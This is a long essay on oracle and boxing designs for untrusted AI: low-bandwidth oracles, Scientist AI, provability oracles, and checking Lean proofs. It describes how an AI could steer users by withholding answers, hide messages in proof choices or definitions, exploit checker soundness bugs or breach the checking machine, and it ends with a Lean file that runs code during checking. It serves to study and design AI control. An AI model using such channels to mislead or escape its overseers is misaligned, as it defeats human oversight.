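Even an oracle that can only say yes or no could deliver a long program to someone who kept asking. A malicious user could describe the program, ask whether its first bit is 1, then ask about the second bit, and so on, getting a 10,000-byte file after 80,000 questions. Operators therefore have to limit the number of questions as well as the length of each answer, and control who may ask. Requiring each answer to be checked before the next question would also prevent this, since nobody can tell whether the first bit of a program is right until they have the rest.

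An oracle might also try something similar without being asked, by answering honestly until people trusted it and then guiding them towards its own goal over many later answers. Limiting its reward to one episode is supposed to remove the motive. In the discussion of *Contest*, however, one participant objected to this reasoning from incentives because training may not produce a system that behaves in the way that earns the most reward. Another noted that gradient descent, the usual training method, doesn't distinguish a system that cares only about the current episode from one that also cares about later ones.

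This objection doesn't affect the list, because an ordinary program can enforce it whatever the oracle's motives are. But the counterfactual oracle and the low-bandwidth oracle's indifference to later questions both depend on training having produced the intended motives. Users who don't trust the generator should therefore count whole sequences of answers instead of the options for each question.

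A different worry is that one bit is enough to choose between two policies. A contestant wanted to ask whether to release an AI that people had become convinced was aligned, and another participant replied that nobody should let the oracle control them with a single bit. In another case from the discussion, an unsafe AI is about to appear, and one of the listed actions would stop it. The oracle has a reason to recommend a different action if the unsafe AI would then give it the maximum reward.

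The best reply is that the users choose what goes on the list. If they include only actions they would be willing to pick at random, the k × p bound limits the damage. They could ask which of 32 harmless experiments to run first, but they couldn't ask whether to release the AI unless they would be willing to decide that by tossing a coin. The reply works, but the restriction rules out many of the decisions for which people would most want a superhuman adviser.

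The list must also already contain the useful answer. Several contestants asked open questions, such as what direction of AI safety research is best, and were told that a low-bandwidth oracle needs a list of answers. This requirement matters less when options are plentiful but hard to compare. People can write down a million experiments, or use every paragraph of the research literature as a list, without knowing which item deserves their attention. Another AI could write new options, but it would also be untrusted, so users would have to examine its text before adding it to the list.

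One contestant proposed an oracle that would not choose from a list. It would guess the forgotten passwords of bitcoin wallets, and a program would copy each guess into the wallet without showing it to anyone. In the terms used here, the generator has an enormous number of possible outputs, but the users retain only the money. Armstrong accepted the entry as being in the spirit of the low-bandwidth design because people would see so little of the output, although it broke the technical definition.

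### Scientist AI

At least one current proposal still includes a component that gives bounded answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes Scientist AI, a planned system for explaining and predicting the world without pursuing goals, and compares it to Armstrong's oracles. A user submits a question X and a possible answer Y, and the system returns the probability that Y is correct. The user has to supply Y, much as users of a low-bandwidth oracle have to supply the list. Even a probability given to six decimal places could carry only about 20 bits.

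The case for the system's safety rests on the claim that every query has one correct probability, given the data and the system's initial assumptions, rather than on the number of bits in the answer. If so, a perfectly trained system would have nothing to choose. A real system would only approximate that probability, and its errors could in principle contain a pattern.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue formally that such a pattern is unlikely to be dangerous. They would train the predictor on a fixed dataset in which most texts appear only as records of who said what. Training would never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. Before releasing an answer, the system would use the predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm is if it gives the answer and if it withholds it. If answering would raise the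 odds of harm by more than a set factor, the system would output "noprediction" instead.

The predictor therefore helps to judge whether its own answers are safe. Bengio and colleagues consider harms that could occur only if it underestimated the danger in a coordinated way across many queries, or by a very large amount. They prove that training produces such a dangerous predictor with probability at most C × R. They group all possible predictors by how well they meet the training objective, and R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training. C is the factor by which training might increase that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

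Like the k × p bound, this one multiplies a base rate by the most that selection can increase it. Anyone can count the k options on a list, but Bengio and colleagues have to argue that C and R are small. Their argument also leaves out honest mistakes, deliberate misuse and interactions between several predictors. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume, more pessimistically, that a single answer can be enough for the AI to escape.

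Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, borrow from earlier work on oracles to deal with predictions that change the outcome. During training they would ask only hypothetical questions about how likely an event would be if the system gave q as its answer. For the fictional company above, answers to the equivalent questions would show that a prediction of 6 leads to a profit of 7.8, while a prediction of 10.5 leads to a profit of 10.5 and so comes true. If several predictions would come true, Bengio and colleagues would have separate code choose between them using explicit rules that people can audit. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to such questions is still an open problem. They are still developing the system at LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal.

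Only part of Scientist AI gives bounded answers. A second component, the generator, writes hypotheses and explanations, which may be misleading. The component that estimates probabilities then evaluates them. The system can also show users the statements behind a probability, and users who read them retain much more information than a single number. Fornasiere and colleagues compare the arrangement to proof systems in which a limited but trustworthy verifier checks the work of a powerful prover that nobody has to trust.

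## Asking for a proof and keeping only the verdict

In mathematics, a simple verifier can completely check a powerful prover's work, so users can then discard the proof and keep only the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky designed the Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle around this fact. People choose a statement and write it in the language of Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF), a standard set of axioms for mathematics. The AI tries to prove the statement and sends a proof of any length to a checker. The checker outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 otherwise, and thermite then destroys the checker with the proof inside it.

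Yudkowsky ended a dialogue with the idea of asking an AI for a proof and keeping only the verdict. Alice wants an AI that only answers questions, and Bob keeps finding ways for it to do harm. She puts it in a sealed chamber on the Moon, then limits its answers to a few bits and controls their timing. When she suggests asking it to choose between two policies, Bob objects that it could favour some future hostile AI. A theorem gives the AI no such choice, because the axioms already determine whether a proof exists. Bob agrees that this system might work, but he thinks it is useless.

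### One bit, in one direction

There are 2 to the power of 8 billion possible one-gigabyte files. The checker reports only whether a file proves the statement, so its verdict carries at most one bit of information, however long the proof is.

A real checker can also crash or take unusually long, and people might notice. In a discussion of AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's earlier proposal to box an untrusted AI using encryption, one participant suggested a simple hardware switch outside the box that passes on only the first bit of the checker's message. Holding that bit until a fixed deadline removes the timing information, as it does for a short list of answers. A crash then counts as a 0.

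| | Generator sends a valid proof | Generator sends anything else |
|---|---|---|
| ZF proves the statement | 1 | 0 |
| ZF does not prove the statement | cannot happen | 0 |

An ordinary yes-or-no oracle can falsely answer either yes or no. Here the generator can always get a 0 by sending nothing, but it cannot get a 1 for a statement that ZF doesn't prove unless the checker has a soundness bug.

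A participant in the same discussion suggested making a false 1 less likely by passing the message to several specialised arbiters. One would check the proof and the others would look for signs that it was tricky or obfuscated. If two arbiters each have a 50% chance of containing a flaw that the AI can exploit, and the flaws are independent, there is a 25% chance that the AI can fool both. Another participant doubted that anyone could know the flaws were independent. If the arbiters always have flaws together, and one message can exploit both, the chance stays at 50%. The arbiters must also report jointly, for example through a switch that sends 1 only if all of them accept. This releases one bit, whereas ten arbiters publishing separate verdicts could release up to ten.

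A 0 is much harder to interpret. Suppose the users think that a statement has a 50% chance of being provable and that the generator would send a valid proof 60% of the time when one exists. A 0 then lowers the chance to 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. But the 60% is a guess about both whether the generator can find a proof and whether it would send one it found. If it withholds every proof, a 0 leaves the chance at 50%.

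Even a perfectly honest generator cannot make zeros reliable in general. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, consider any program that proposes candidate proofs, checks each one and gives up after a number of attempts that it computes in advance. Its yes is always correct, but it answers no, or zero, for infinitely many provable statements. If it were wrong about only finitely many, adding a table of the right answers for those would produce a program that decides for every statement whether a proof exists. Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no such program is possible. A better generator finds more proofs in the same number of attempts, but the program still misses infinitely many. The theorem doesn't identify the statements the program gets wrong, so it gives no error rate for the questions people ask.

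Users can learn more by also asking for a proof of the statement's negation in a separate run. A 1 in either run settles the question, but two zeros leave it open. Some statements will always produce two zeros. For example, if ZF is consistent, it can neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets.

A generator can also steer people by withholding proofs. If users submit 100 statements and the generator can prove them all, it can return any pattern of ones and zeros, which conveys up to 100 bits. Every 1 would be correct, but researchers who built on those results would be working on subjects the generator had picked. Kang and Kim argue that a failed search wastes little besides the computing budget, because mathematicians don't take it as evidence that no proof exists. That is true if the generator does its best, but a hostile one can still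 gain from returning a 0, because the result can affect what people choose to work on next.

### Long answers that leave nothing to choose

The same design works for any problem in the class NP. These are yes-or-no questions for which every yes has a certificate that a program can check quickly, in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's size. "Is there a set of at least 300 vectors in eight dimensions with no forbidden triple?" is such a question, and the set is the certificate. A later proposal's "NP-Oracle" sends its certificate to a checker, which again releases one bit and destroys the rest.

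The verdict tells the users that a solution exists, but they often want the solution itself. If many certificates would pass, releasing one lets the generator choose which. The proposal removes this choice by asking for the shortest certificate, or the first in alphabetical order if several tie for shortest. The users can find it one bit at a time.

For example, suppose the certificates for some problem are 0110, 1001 and 1011. The users ask whether any certificate starts with 0, and the answer is yes. None starts with 00, so the second bit is 1. None starts with 010, so the third bit is also 1, and a last question gives 0110. Every no needs a proof, just like every yes. Otherwise the generator could falsely answer no to the first question and then choose whether to lead the users to 1001 or 1011.

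An ordinary yes-or-no oracle that spells out a program bit by bit can choose every bit, but here the question determines them all. If the users discard everything unless they get a proven answer at every step, a 10,000-bit certificate gives the generator only one bit of bandwidth, because the generator can only choose whether to deliver it.

"No" answers are difficult to prove because a certificate can show that something exists, but there is usually no short certificate showing that it doesn't. The proposal instead uses interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover and a limited verifier exchange messages and the verifier makes random choices that the prover cannot see.

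A standard example is proving that two networks are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one of the two at random, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. If the networks are different, a sufficiently powerful prover can always tell. If they are the same apart from their labels, the prover can only guess, and is right half the time. Its chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. A yes from an interactive proof can therefore be wrong, but users can make the chance of that as small as they like by adding rounds.

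The proposal calls this version an IP-Oracle. It lets the verifier check answers to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. Without randomness, the verifier could only check answers to problems in NP, even with interaction.

The AI may be unable to solve many of these problems, and even when it can, answering the verifier's questions could take far more computation than finding the solution. The AI can also still steer its users by withholding answers, which the proposal's author considers a potentially fatal obstacle. Users could stop using an AI they suspect of this, or compare several AIs on problems of different difficulty, but they would need to know how hard each problem is. They could also commit in advance to which question they will ask after each possible response. That removes the AI's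 influence over their reactions, but only if they can write a good plan without its help. The sandbox must also guarantee that there is no other way out.

An answer can be harmful even if the AI didn't choose it. If users ask for the shortest design that meets a specification, and the specification fails to rule out some danger, the shortest design may well have that danger.

### Knowing what to ask

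Bob objects that mathematicians seldom know in advance which theorem to ask about. Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is provable. He asks how that would save the world. She replies that the oracle could advance mathematics by more than people would manage in two centuries. Bob accepts that some fields would be decades ahead, but he estimates that the oracle would have sped up research at MIRI, Yudkowsky's own institute, by a week or a month. He says that most of the work there was finding theorems worth proving, and that once researchers knew exactly which theorem they wanted, they almost always knew within days whether it held.

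Alice then proposes letting the AI suggest theorems, such as a framework for AI systems that build trustworthy successors. Bob worries that the AI would hide a trick in the framework that lets it take over later. The bit count supports his worry, because an AI that may write any statement of 200 printable characters has up to about 1,314 bits of choice, and a valid proof doesn't reduce the statement's influence on whoever adopts it. If the AI can only pick from 1,024 conjectures that people have written, it has just 10 bits, but then people have to supply the ideas.

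Bob calls the machine useless because it couldn't prevent a catastrophe from other AI systems, even though it could put parts of mathematics decades ahead. The NP-Oracle proposal is more hopeful but agrees about most of the examples. Such an oracle could clearly design software and hardware to a specification, find security holes and break codes, but this probably wouldn't be enough to prevent a catastrophe. Designs for molecular machines might be enough if someone could specify them mathematically, which may not be possible. Both sides therefore see the lack of precise questions as the main obstacle.

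### OpenAI's manuscripts as a test

In 2026 mathematicians received many proofs from an AI, which allows a rough test of how useful the verdicts alone would have been. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems and form 372 families, each with a main result and sometimes alternative proofs or consequences. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

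Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that only about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error, which left 719, and revised fourteen others. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could have problems.

A fixed procedure produced all but two of the results. One of the two is a proof of the Hodge conjecture, a major problem in geometry, for a special class of objects called CM abelian varieties. The other, a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis, is that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. The second does have a Lean formalisation, but Kang and Kim note that the catalogue of formal proofs that includes it lists its own review status as unchecked, so someone may still have to compare the formal statement with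 the claim. The independent mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release had not endorsed the findings either, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

To use a provability oracle, people would first have had to write the 4,000 problems as formal statements. If each family counts as one problem, 42% of 372 families is about 156 problems, so the oracle would have returned about 156 ones and more than 3,800 zeros. A zero could mean that the model had failed, that the opposite statement was true, or that a correct proof existed but nobody had formalised it yet.

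Some of the 1s would have been very valuable. The release includes a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Computer scientists have already proved many theorems of the form "if this conjecture is true, no fast algorithm can do better than this" (assuming, as nearly all of them do, that P and NP are different). A reliable 1 for the claimed proof would establish the conclusions of all those theorems without anyone reading the proof.

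Other verdicts would have left out most of what people wanted. Later in October, OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that there is a limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a particular problem. With only the verdict, computer scientists would know to stop relying on the hypothesis, but they wouldn't have a faster algorithm.

The clearest evidence is the 166-page solution to the Navier-Stokes problem that OpenAI published in September, a month before the big release. The problem asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Mathematicians accepted the solution mainly because its Lean code compiled, but few could follow the argument, so for a while they had little more than the verdict. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University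 who uses AI in his own work: "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much." Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on the same problem, told NPR that a deeper understanding of the equations could give researchers new tools for complicated flows and better models of turbulence. Knowing only that the equations can break down doesn't provide those tools.

Twenty-five Fields Medal winners made the same point more generally in a joint letter, writing that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. OpenAI seems to have accepted at least part of this criticism. It published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results with the October manuscripts, and promised better explanations in future papers and money for workshops on understanding them. The Association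 for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, still denied that the release advanced mathematics, according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*. A list of true-or-false verdicts would probably not have satisfied the association either.

Mathematicians have to read the argument to gain understanding, but the provability oracle destroys it. At 3,000 printable characters per page, a 166-page paper can carry up to about 3.3 million bits. The verdict doesn't guarantee that all of that text is correct. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Navier-Stokes paper and its Lean code do not match. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

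### A verdict with the proof withheld

On 26 October OpenAI came close to releasing only a verdict. It announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, but it gave the 1,147-page proof only to a committee of five physicists. Peter Woit of Columbia University complained in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* that the announcement didn't make clear what "existence" meant, so readers had a verdict without knowing exactly what had been proved. That could not happen with a provability oracle, since people write the exact statement before the AI starts.

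On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied. It published about a million lines of Lean code but not the prose explanation, which its members did not claim to understand fully. Edward Witten, who helped write the official description of the problem, called the result a "very important milestone" in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, but doubted that it would change how physicists work. They already trusted the theory because its predictions are extremely accurate. A yes answer that people already consider 99% likely gives them only about 0.015 bits of information.

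Once the code was available, outsiders could dispute the claim. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit argued that the code proves a weak kind of existence that the official description explicitly excludes. He reported in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the committee eventually released the 1,147 pages too, after what the committee called "a good deal of controversy". Withholding them had by then lost much of its effect, because within hours of the code's release other groups had begun using AI agents to write their own explanations of the proof from the code.

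## Fixing the statement and deciding what to keep of the proof

A checker's verdict applies only to the formal statement it is given, so somebody has to get that statement right before the search for a proof begins. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is a useful example because people wrote the statements, a machine found the proofs, and anyone can read both. Its best-known result dates from July 2024, and later systems have surpassed it.

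### How AlphaProof learned from verdicts

AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero, the learning method behind earlier programs that taught themselves chess and Go. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the developers trained a Gemini model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. The model turned about a million problems into a large library of formal statements, which AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove. Whenever Lean accepted a proof, the developers used it to train the language model, which could then attempt harder problems. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues published the method in *Nature* in November 2025. According to the press release from Nature Asia (2025), AlphaProof trained on 80 million formal statements.

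Translation errors do little damage in this kind of training. If the translator turns a true theorem into a false statement, AlphaProof can practise by disproving it, and Lean checks the disproof just as reliably. The errors matter only when somebody wants the answer to a particular question.

AlphaProof's search works like a board game. *AlphaProof Paper* (2025), a reader's notes on a blog post by co-author Julian Schrittwieser, describes a tree in which every node is an unfinished proof and every move is a tactic. Some moves create several goals. Induction, for example, requires one proof for 0 and another for the step from n to n + 1. Both must succeed, so AlphaProof values such a move by the harder of the two.

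At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate geometry system solved a fourth. Together they earned 28 of 42 points, one point below the threshold for a gold medal. The students had two sessions of four and a half hours, but the systems needed up to three days for some problems. During the contest, AlphaProof generated variations of the problems and trained on its proofs of those variations until it found full solutions to the original problems.

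Leo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, lists several later results in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026). Aristotle, a system built by the company Harmonic, reached gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad, and Axiom solved all 12 problems of that year's Putnam, a contest for university students. Other systems then attempted open problems, many of them from the hundreds left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes a Lean proof by GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle as the first that people regarded as a fully autonomous solution to an Erdős problem. OpenAI's manuscripts followed later the same year.

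### Who writes the question, and who supplies the answer

People translated the 2024 contest problems into Lean by hand. They also had to decide how much to leave to AlphaProof, because all three problems it solved ask for an answer as well as a proof. The answers are a set of real numbers, a set of pairs of positive integers, and the smallest possible value of a constant. In the discussion *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (2024), team member Eric Wieser confirmed that the translators had left a blank for AlphaProof to fill, instead of putting the answer into the statement and asking only for a proof. The published files contain the finished answers, which makes it look as though people had supplied them.

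A problem with a blank can look like this in Lean, where `sorry` marks a missing part:

```lean
def answer : Set ℕ := sorry

theorem result : {n : ℕ | n * n = n} = answer := by
  sorry
```

The solver should define `answer` as {0, 1} and prove that no other natural number equals its own square. But it could instead copy the question, `{n : ℕ | n * n = n}`, into the blank. The proof would then be the single word `rfl`, which Lean accepts because both sides are the same.

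*IMO Lean formalization conventions*, by Joseph Myers, shows the same trick with Fermat's Last Theorem. Myers chaired the committee that selected the 2024 problems and helped to score the AI systems' solutions. His example asks for which exponents n the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Answering {1, 2} requires a proof of the theorem, but copying the question as the answer does not. Myers wants a person to inspect every answer because there is no general automatic test for what counts as one.

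A valid proof of `result` determines the set, so the generator can only choose how to write it, such as {0, 1}, {1, 0} or all numbers below 2. That choice can carry a few bits beyond the verdict, but the reviewer can remove them by rewriting the answer and having Lean check that the two sets are equal.

Other questions have more than one correct answer. In one of de Moura's examples, the task is to provide a number called `large` and a proof that it is greater than 37. The number 38 passes, but so does a million-digit number that encodes a program. Permitting only numbers below 1,024 leaves 986 choices, or almost 10 bits. Requiring the smallest number greater than 37 leaves only 38.

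Whoever writes the statement can also make the solver's task easier. Myers mentions benchmark problems that ask for only one direction of an "if and only if". All five non-geometry problems at the 2025 olympiad asked for an answer. In *IMO 2025 problem statements*, Myers (2025) published his own Lean versions and urged AI developers to use a common set. The English texts can be unreliable too. *The formal-imo benchmark*, a collection of Lean statements of past olympiad problems, took many of its English texts from copies on other sites and warns that these copies often contradict each other.

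### A correct proof of an easier problem

On 30 November 2025, Nguyễn told the Lean community that Aristotle had proved one of Erdős's open problems by itself, and asked whether that was a big deal (Nguyễn, 2025, *Erdos 124 AI Solution*). Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and prominent Lean user, wanted someone who knew the problem to confirm the formal statement first.

Problem 124 starts with different whole numbers d₁, …, dᵣ, each at least 3, such that

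1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1.

The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Their powers form a list: 3, 9, 27, ...; 4, 16, 64, ...; and 7, 49, 343, .... The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers from this list, with each entry used at most once.

The difficulty depends on whether the list also includes the zeroth powers, which give one extra 1 for each dᵢ. If it does, a short argument settles the question. Suppose we go through the list in increasing order and the next power is x. The earlier powers of each dᵢ add up to at least (x − 1)/(dᵢ − 1), so by the condition above, the total T of all the earlier powers is at least x − 1. If sums of these powers give every whole number from 0 to T, then adding x to those sums extends the range to T + x without a gap, because x is at most T + 1. Every whole number is therefore a sum of powers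 from the list.

Without the 1s, this argument fails at the first step, because no power on the list is small enough to make 1 or 2. Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li posed the version without the 1s in 1996 for numbers with no common factor, and proved it for 3, 4 and 7.

Aristotle proved the version with the 1s. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, confirmed in the same discussion that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question in at least one place. But Bloom thought mathematicians could learn nothing about the harder version from the proof. He compared the version Aristotle proved to a competition problem in difficulty and doubted that anyone had seriously tried to solve it before. Erdős may have miswritten his conjecture when he repeated it in 1997, though Bloom called this pure speculation.

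Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematicians Boris Alexeev and Terence Tao. Alexeev, who ran Aristotle on the problem, believed the Lean statement was faithful to the one on Bloom's website. Tao said that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis and that Aristotle had solved a "weaker version of the problem". Both can be right, since the translation into Lean could be accurate even if the website's text was not what Erdős meant. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* now lists the two versions as separate Lean theorems. One concerns sums of powers starting from exponent 0, and the other concerns sums starting from any exponent k other than 0. A user who had kept only the verdict "problem 124: proved" could easily have believed that the 1996 conjecture was settled.

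Cases like this become more likely when people run a prover on a collection of problems. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 open problems are easy only because of an error in the statement. If a system solves 90% of those but only 1% of the other 980, it will report about 28 solutions, and 18 of them will be to the wrong problem. The share of such solutions will shrink as the system gets better at real research problems.

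Lean's arithmetic conventions can also cause mistakes in the statement. Myers points out that division by zero gives 0 in Lean, and that for natural numbers 3 − 5 is 0 and division rounds down. If someone had stated problem 124 with natural-number division, 1/(d − 1) would be 0 for every d of at least 3. No choice of numbers would then meet the condition, so the theorem would be true because it applied to nothing, and the kernel would rightly accept a very short proof of it.

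One of the 2024 olympiad problems contained a similar trap. It asks how many different values an expression can take, and Lean's usual function for counting the members of a set returns 0 for an infinite set, just as it does for an empty one. AlphaProof's version of the problem therefore also required the set to be finite.

### Reviewing statements and definitions

These cases suggest a procedure for someone who plans to rely on a verdict:

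1. Write the question in ordinary language, translate it into Lean, and store the Lean file where the generator cannot change it.
2. Compare the question with its original source and with any later versions. This is the only step here that would reliably have caught the discrepancy in problem 124.
3. Read every definition that the statement uses, including definitions inside other definitions. Use the standard library's version where there is one. Check each division, subtraction and count, and check whether numbering starts at 0 or 1.
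4. Prove that at least one example meets the conditions. For problem 124, 3, 4 and 7 should qualify, and this test fails immediately with rounded division.
5. Prove a few known special cases, and disprove a few statements that ought to be false.
6. Ask someone who knows the subject but did not write the Lean version to compare it with the question.
7. If a proof arrives, look at any answer the generator supplied. If a famous problem has a surprisingly short proof, repeat the earlier steps before announcing anything.

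Some of this is already common practice. Google DeepMind's library *Formal Conjectures* includes test statements, which work like the small tests programmers write for new code. For a 2026 benchmark of 68 conjectures, Epoch AI took 50 of the Lean statements from this library and generated the rest automatically, and Bloom then reviewed each generated statement. A model can succeed by proving either the conjecture or its negation, and a careless statement could make either one easy to prove.

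Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, tried a stricter division of labour. Over five weeks he directed AI agents that produced verified software and a processor design. He read only statements, not proofs, and the agents also had to restate the statements in simpler terms. Lean checked that each proved statement implied its restatement, so what he read could be weaker than what the agents had proved, but not stronger. Agents that failed to find a proof could not weaken the statement. The project's log for two weeks in July lists 255 errors, some of them in statements, but no incorrect proofs.

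Hickey is a specialist in formal methods and was reporting on his own project, without a comparison group. The log shows that an expert can work this way, and that many mistakes can remain even when every proof is correct. The number of errors he missed in the statements is unknown.

### Any two proofs count as the same

Once a proof has passed, it makes no difference to later theorems in Lean how it went. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, a rule known as proof irrelevance. The rule itself has a one-word proof:

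```lean
example (p : Prop) (h₁ h₂ : p) : h₁ = h₂ := rfl
```

Here `h₁` and `h₂` are any two proofs of `p`. One might be three lines long and the other a million, but no theorem can be true of one and false of the other.

The rule even covers proofs that something exists. A generator might prove that some number is greater than 37 by using 38, or by using a number that encodes a message. Lean's `Classical.choose` function turns such a proof into a number for use in later theorems. Since the two proofs are equal, the function yields the same number for both, so the message stays in the proof. Lean's logic guarantees only that this number exceeds 37.

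Definitions that supply data have no such protection. If the generator defines `large` as 38 rather than 39, later theorems can use the fact that it is even. There are 1,024 functions that assign yes or no to each of ten inputs, so the generator's choice among them can carry 10 bits. A theorem that specifies the function's value for every input removes that choice. Lean then treats any two functions that satisfy the theorem as equal, although one may take a second to run and the other a century.

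Lean's logic treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, a rule called proof irrelevance, but the files containing them can still differ. People, tactics and other programs can read a stored proof. The two proofs can also rely on different axioms, which matters to anyone who doesn't accept all of them.

HOL Light, another proof assistant, goes further and normally keeps no proof objects. Its kernel, about 500 lines of code, defines a protected data type called a theorem, and only the kernel's basic rules can create values of that type. For example, one rule takes the theorems a = b and b = c and returns the theorem a = c. The kernel checks each step as it happens and keeps only the result. To check the proof again, users have to rerun the original script.

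HOL Light discards proofs by default, which is a drawback if the generator is not trusted. The proof script is a program that runs alongside the kernel, so users must also rely on the programming language to keep the script from tampering with the kernel. A Lean proof object is only data, which users can copy to a separate machine and check with another kernel. This makes the object useful even if they delete it an hour later.

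### Four choices after a proof has passed

| Choice | Retained output |
|---|---|
| Discard the proof | the verdict on a statement that people wrote |
| Archive it for machines to check again | the verdict, with a stored file that nobody reads |
| Let people read it | the whole argument, including names, comments and odd steps |
| Import its definitions into a library | every imported definition, and whatever people later build on it |

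Discarding the proof works well for small questions within a larger project. In the discussion of AlphaProof's results, the mathematician Kim Morrison described the common situation of a researcher who wants to get from A to C, thinks of an intermediate statement B, and wants to know whether A implies B before spending more time on it. Morrison thought a plain "Yes" would be incredibly useful, even from an AI whose proof nobody could understand. Another participant replied that the "Yes" is less useful if it takes more computing than an ordinary mathematician can afford.

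However, users cannot recheck a deleted proof. If someone later finds a soundness bug in the checker, users have to give up the result or ask the generator for a new proof, which it may then withhold. Users can avoid this with little effort by archiving the proof object, without the original file's comments and layout, together with the exact statement and the versions of Lean and its library. The archive adds nothing to the retained output as long as only checkers open it and nobody trains a model on it.

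A generated proof may be hard to read. People wrote the explanatory comments in AlphaProof's published solutions. Floris van Doorn, another participant in the discussion, found that one of the solutions begins with a proof by induction on the number 12. The base case contains all of the substantive argument, and the induction step is trivial. Elsewhere, the code contains symbols that have no effect. Nothing suggests that these oddities carry a message, but a hostile generator could use such free choices to send one.

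A trusted person can reduce this risk by rewriting the argument, as Sothanaphan did for problem 728 to make the proof more accessible. Readers then get the generator's ideas without its names, comments and detours. For problem 124, someone posted a short description of the proof in ordinary mathematics, and Bloom recommended it to anyone who wanted to judge how hard the problem was.

Importing definitions needs the most care, because they determine what later statements mean. It is also tempting, because many research questions need definitions that have not yet been formalized. Buzzard gives the example of the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which claims that two quantities attached to an elliptic curve are equal. In late 2025, Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, defined elliptic curves but neither quantity. In May 2026, de Moura estimated that Mathlib needed fewer than 1,000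 more definitions to cover all of modern research mathematics, and an AI could write many of them quickly.

If one of these definitions is subtly wrong, every theorem that uses it can have a valid proof and still not state what its users intended. Suppose a library's function for sums of distinct powers started at exponent 0 when its users thought it started at 1. Every proof meant for the 1996 version of problem 124 would then prove the easy version instead. An imported lemma is less risky, because later work depends only on its statement, which people can review in the usual way.

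When people can write a definition themselves, even a clumsy one, they can ask for a proof that it equals the generated definition, use that proof to transfer any theorems they want, and delete the generated one. Otherwise, somebody has to read the generated definition line by line and apply the tests in the review procedure to it, just as they would to any theorem about it.

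## Checking a proof that may have been built to deceive

Once people have settled on a statement, the generator returns a Lean file that is supposed to prove it. The quickest check is to open the file in an editor and see whether Lean reports an error. That is usually enough between colleagues, but a hostile generator can write a file that compiles without errors and proves nothing. In 2026 several people, most of them with help from AI, produced false proofs that passed much stricter checks.

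### A wrong verdict and a breach

A hostile file can cause two kinds of failure. If it exploits a soundness bug, the checker accepts a proof of something false, and the verdict is wrong but still only one bit. In a breach, code in the file takes over the checking machine, and the generator can send out as much data as the machine can. Over a connection that carries one megabyte per second, that is eight million bits per second.

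A generator can steer the users of a provability oracle by withholding proofs, but if the kernel is sound, every answer of 1 is still correct. If the generator knows of a soundness bug in the kernel, some of those answers may be false. The damage can spread if users add a false theorem to a library. A false theorem and a proof of its negation together imply every statement, so even an honest prover could use that library to "prove" anything, and any kernel would accept the proof.

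In a breach, the code could change the verdict, alter the software that checks the next proof, or write a message into a log that somebody reads. A hardware switch that passes on only one bit, like the one suggested for a boxed AI, would block such messages, but it would still pass on a false 1.

### From a file to a verdict

Lean compiles the following file without reporting an error:

```lean
#eval IO.println "This runs during the check"

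def Square (n : Nat) : Prop := True    -- should be: ∃ k, k * k = n
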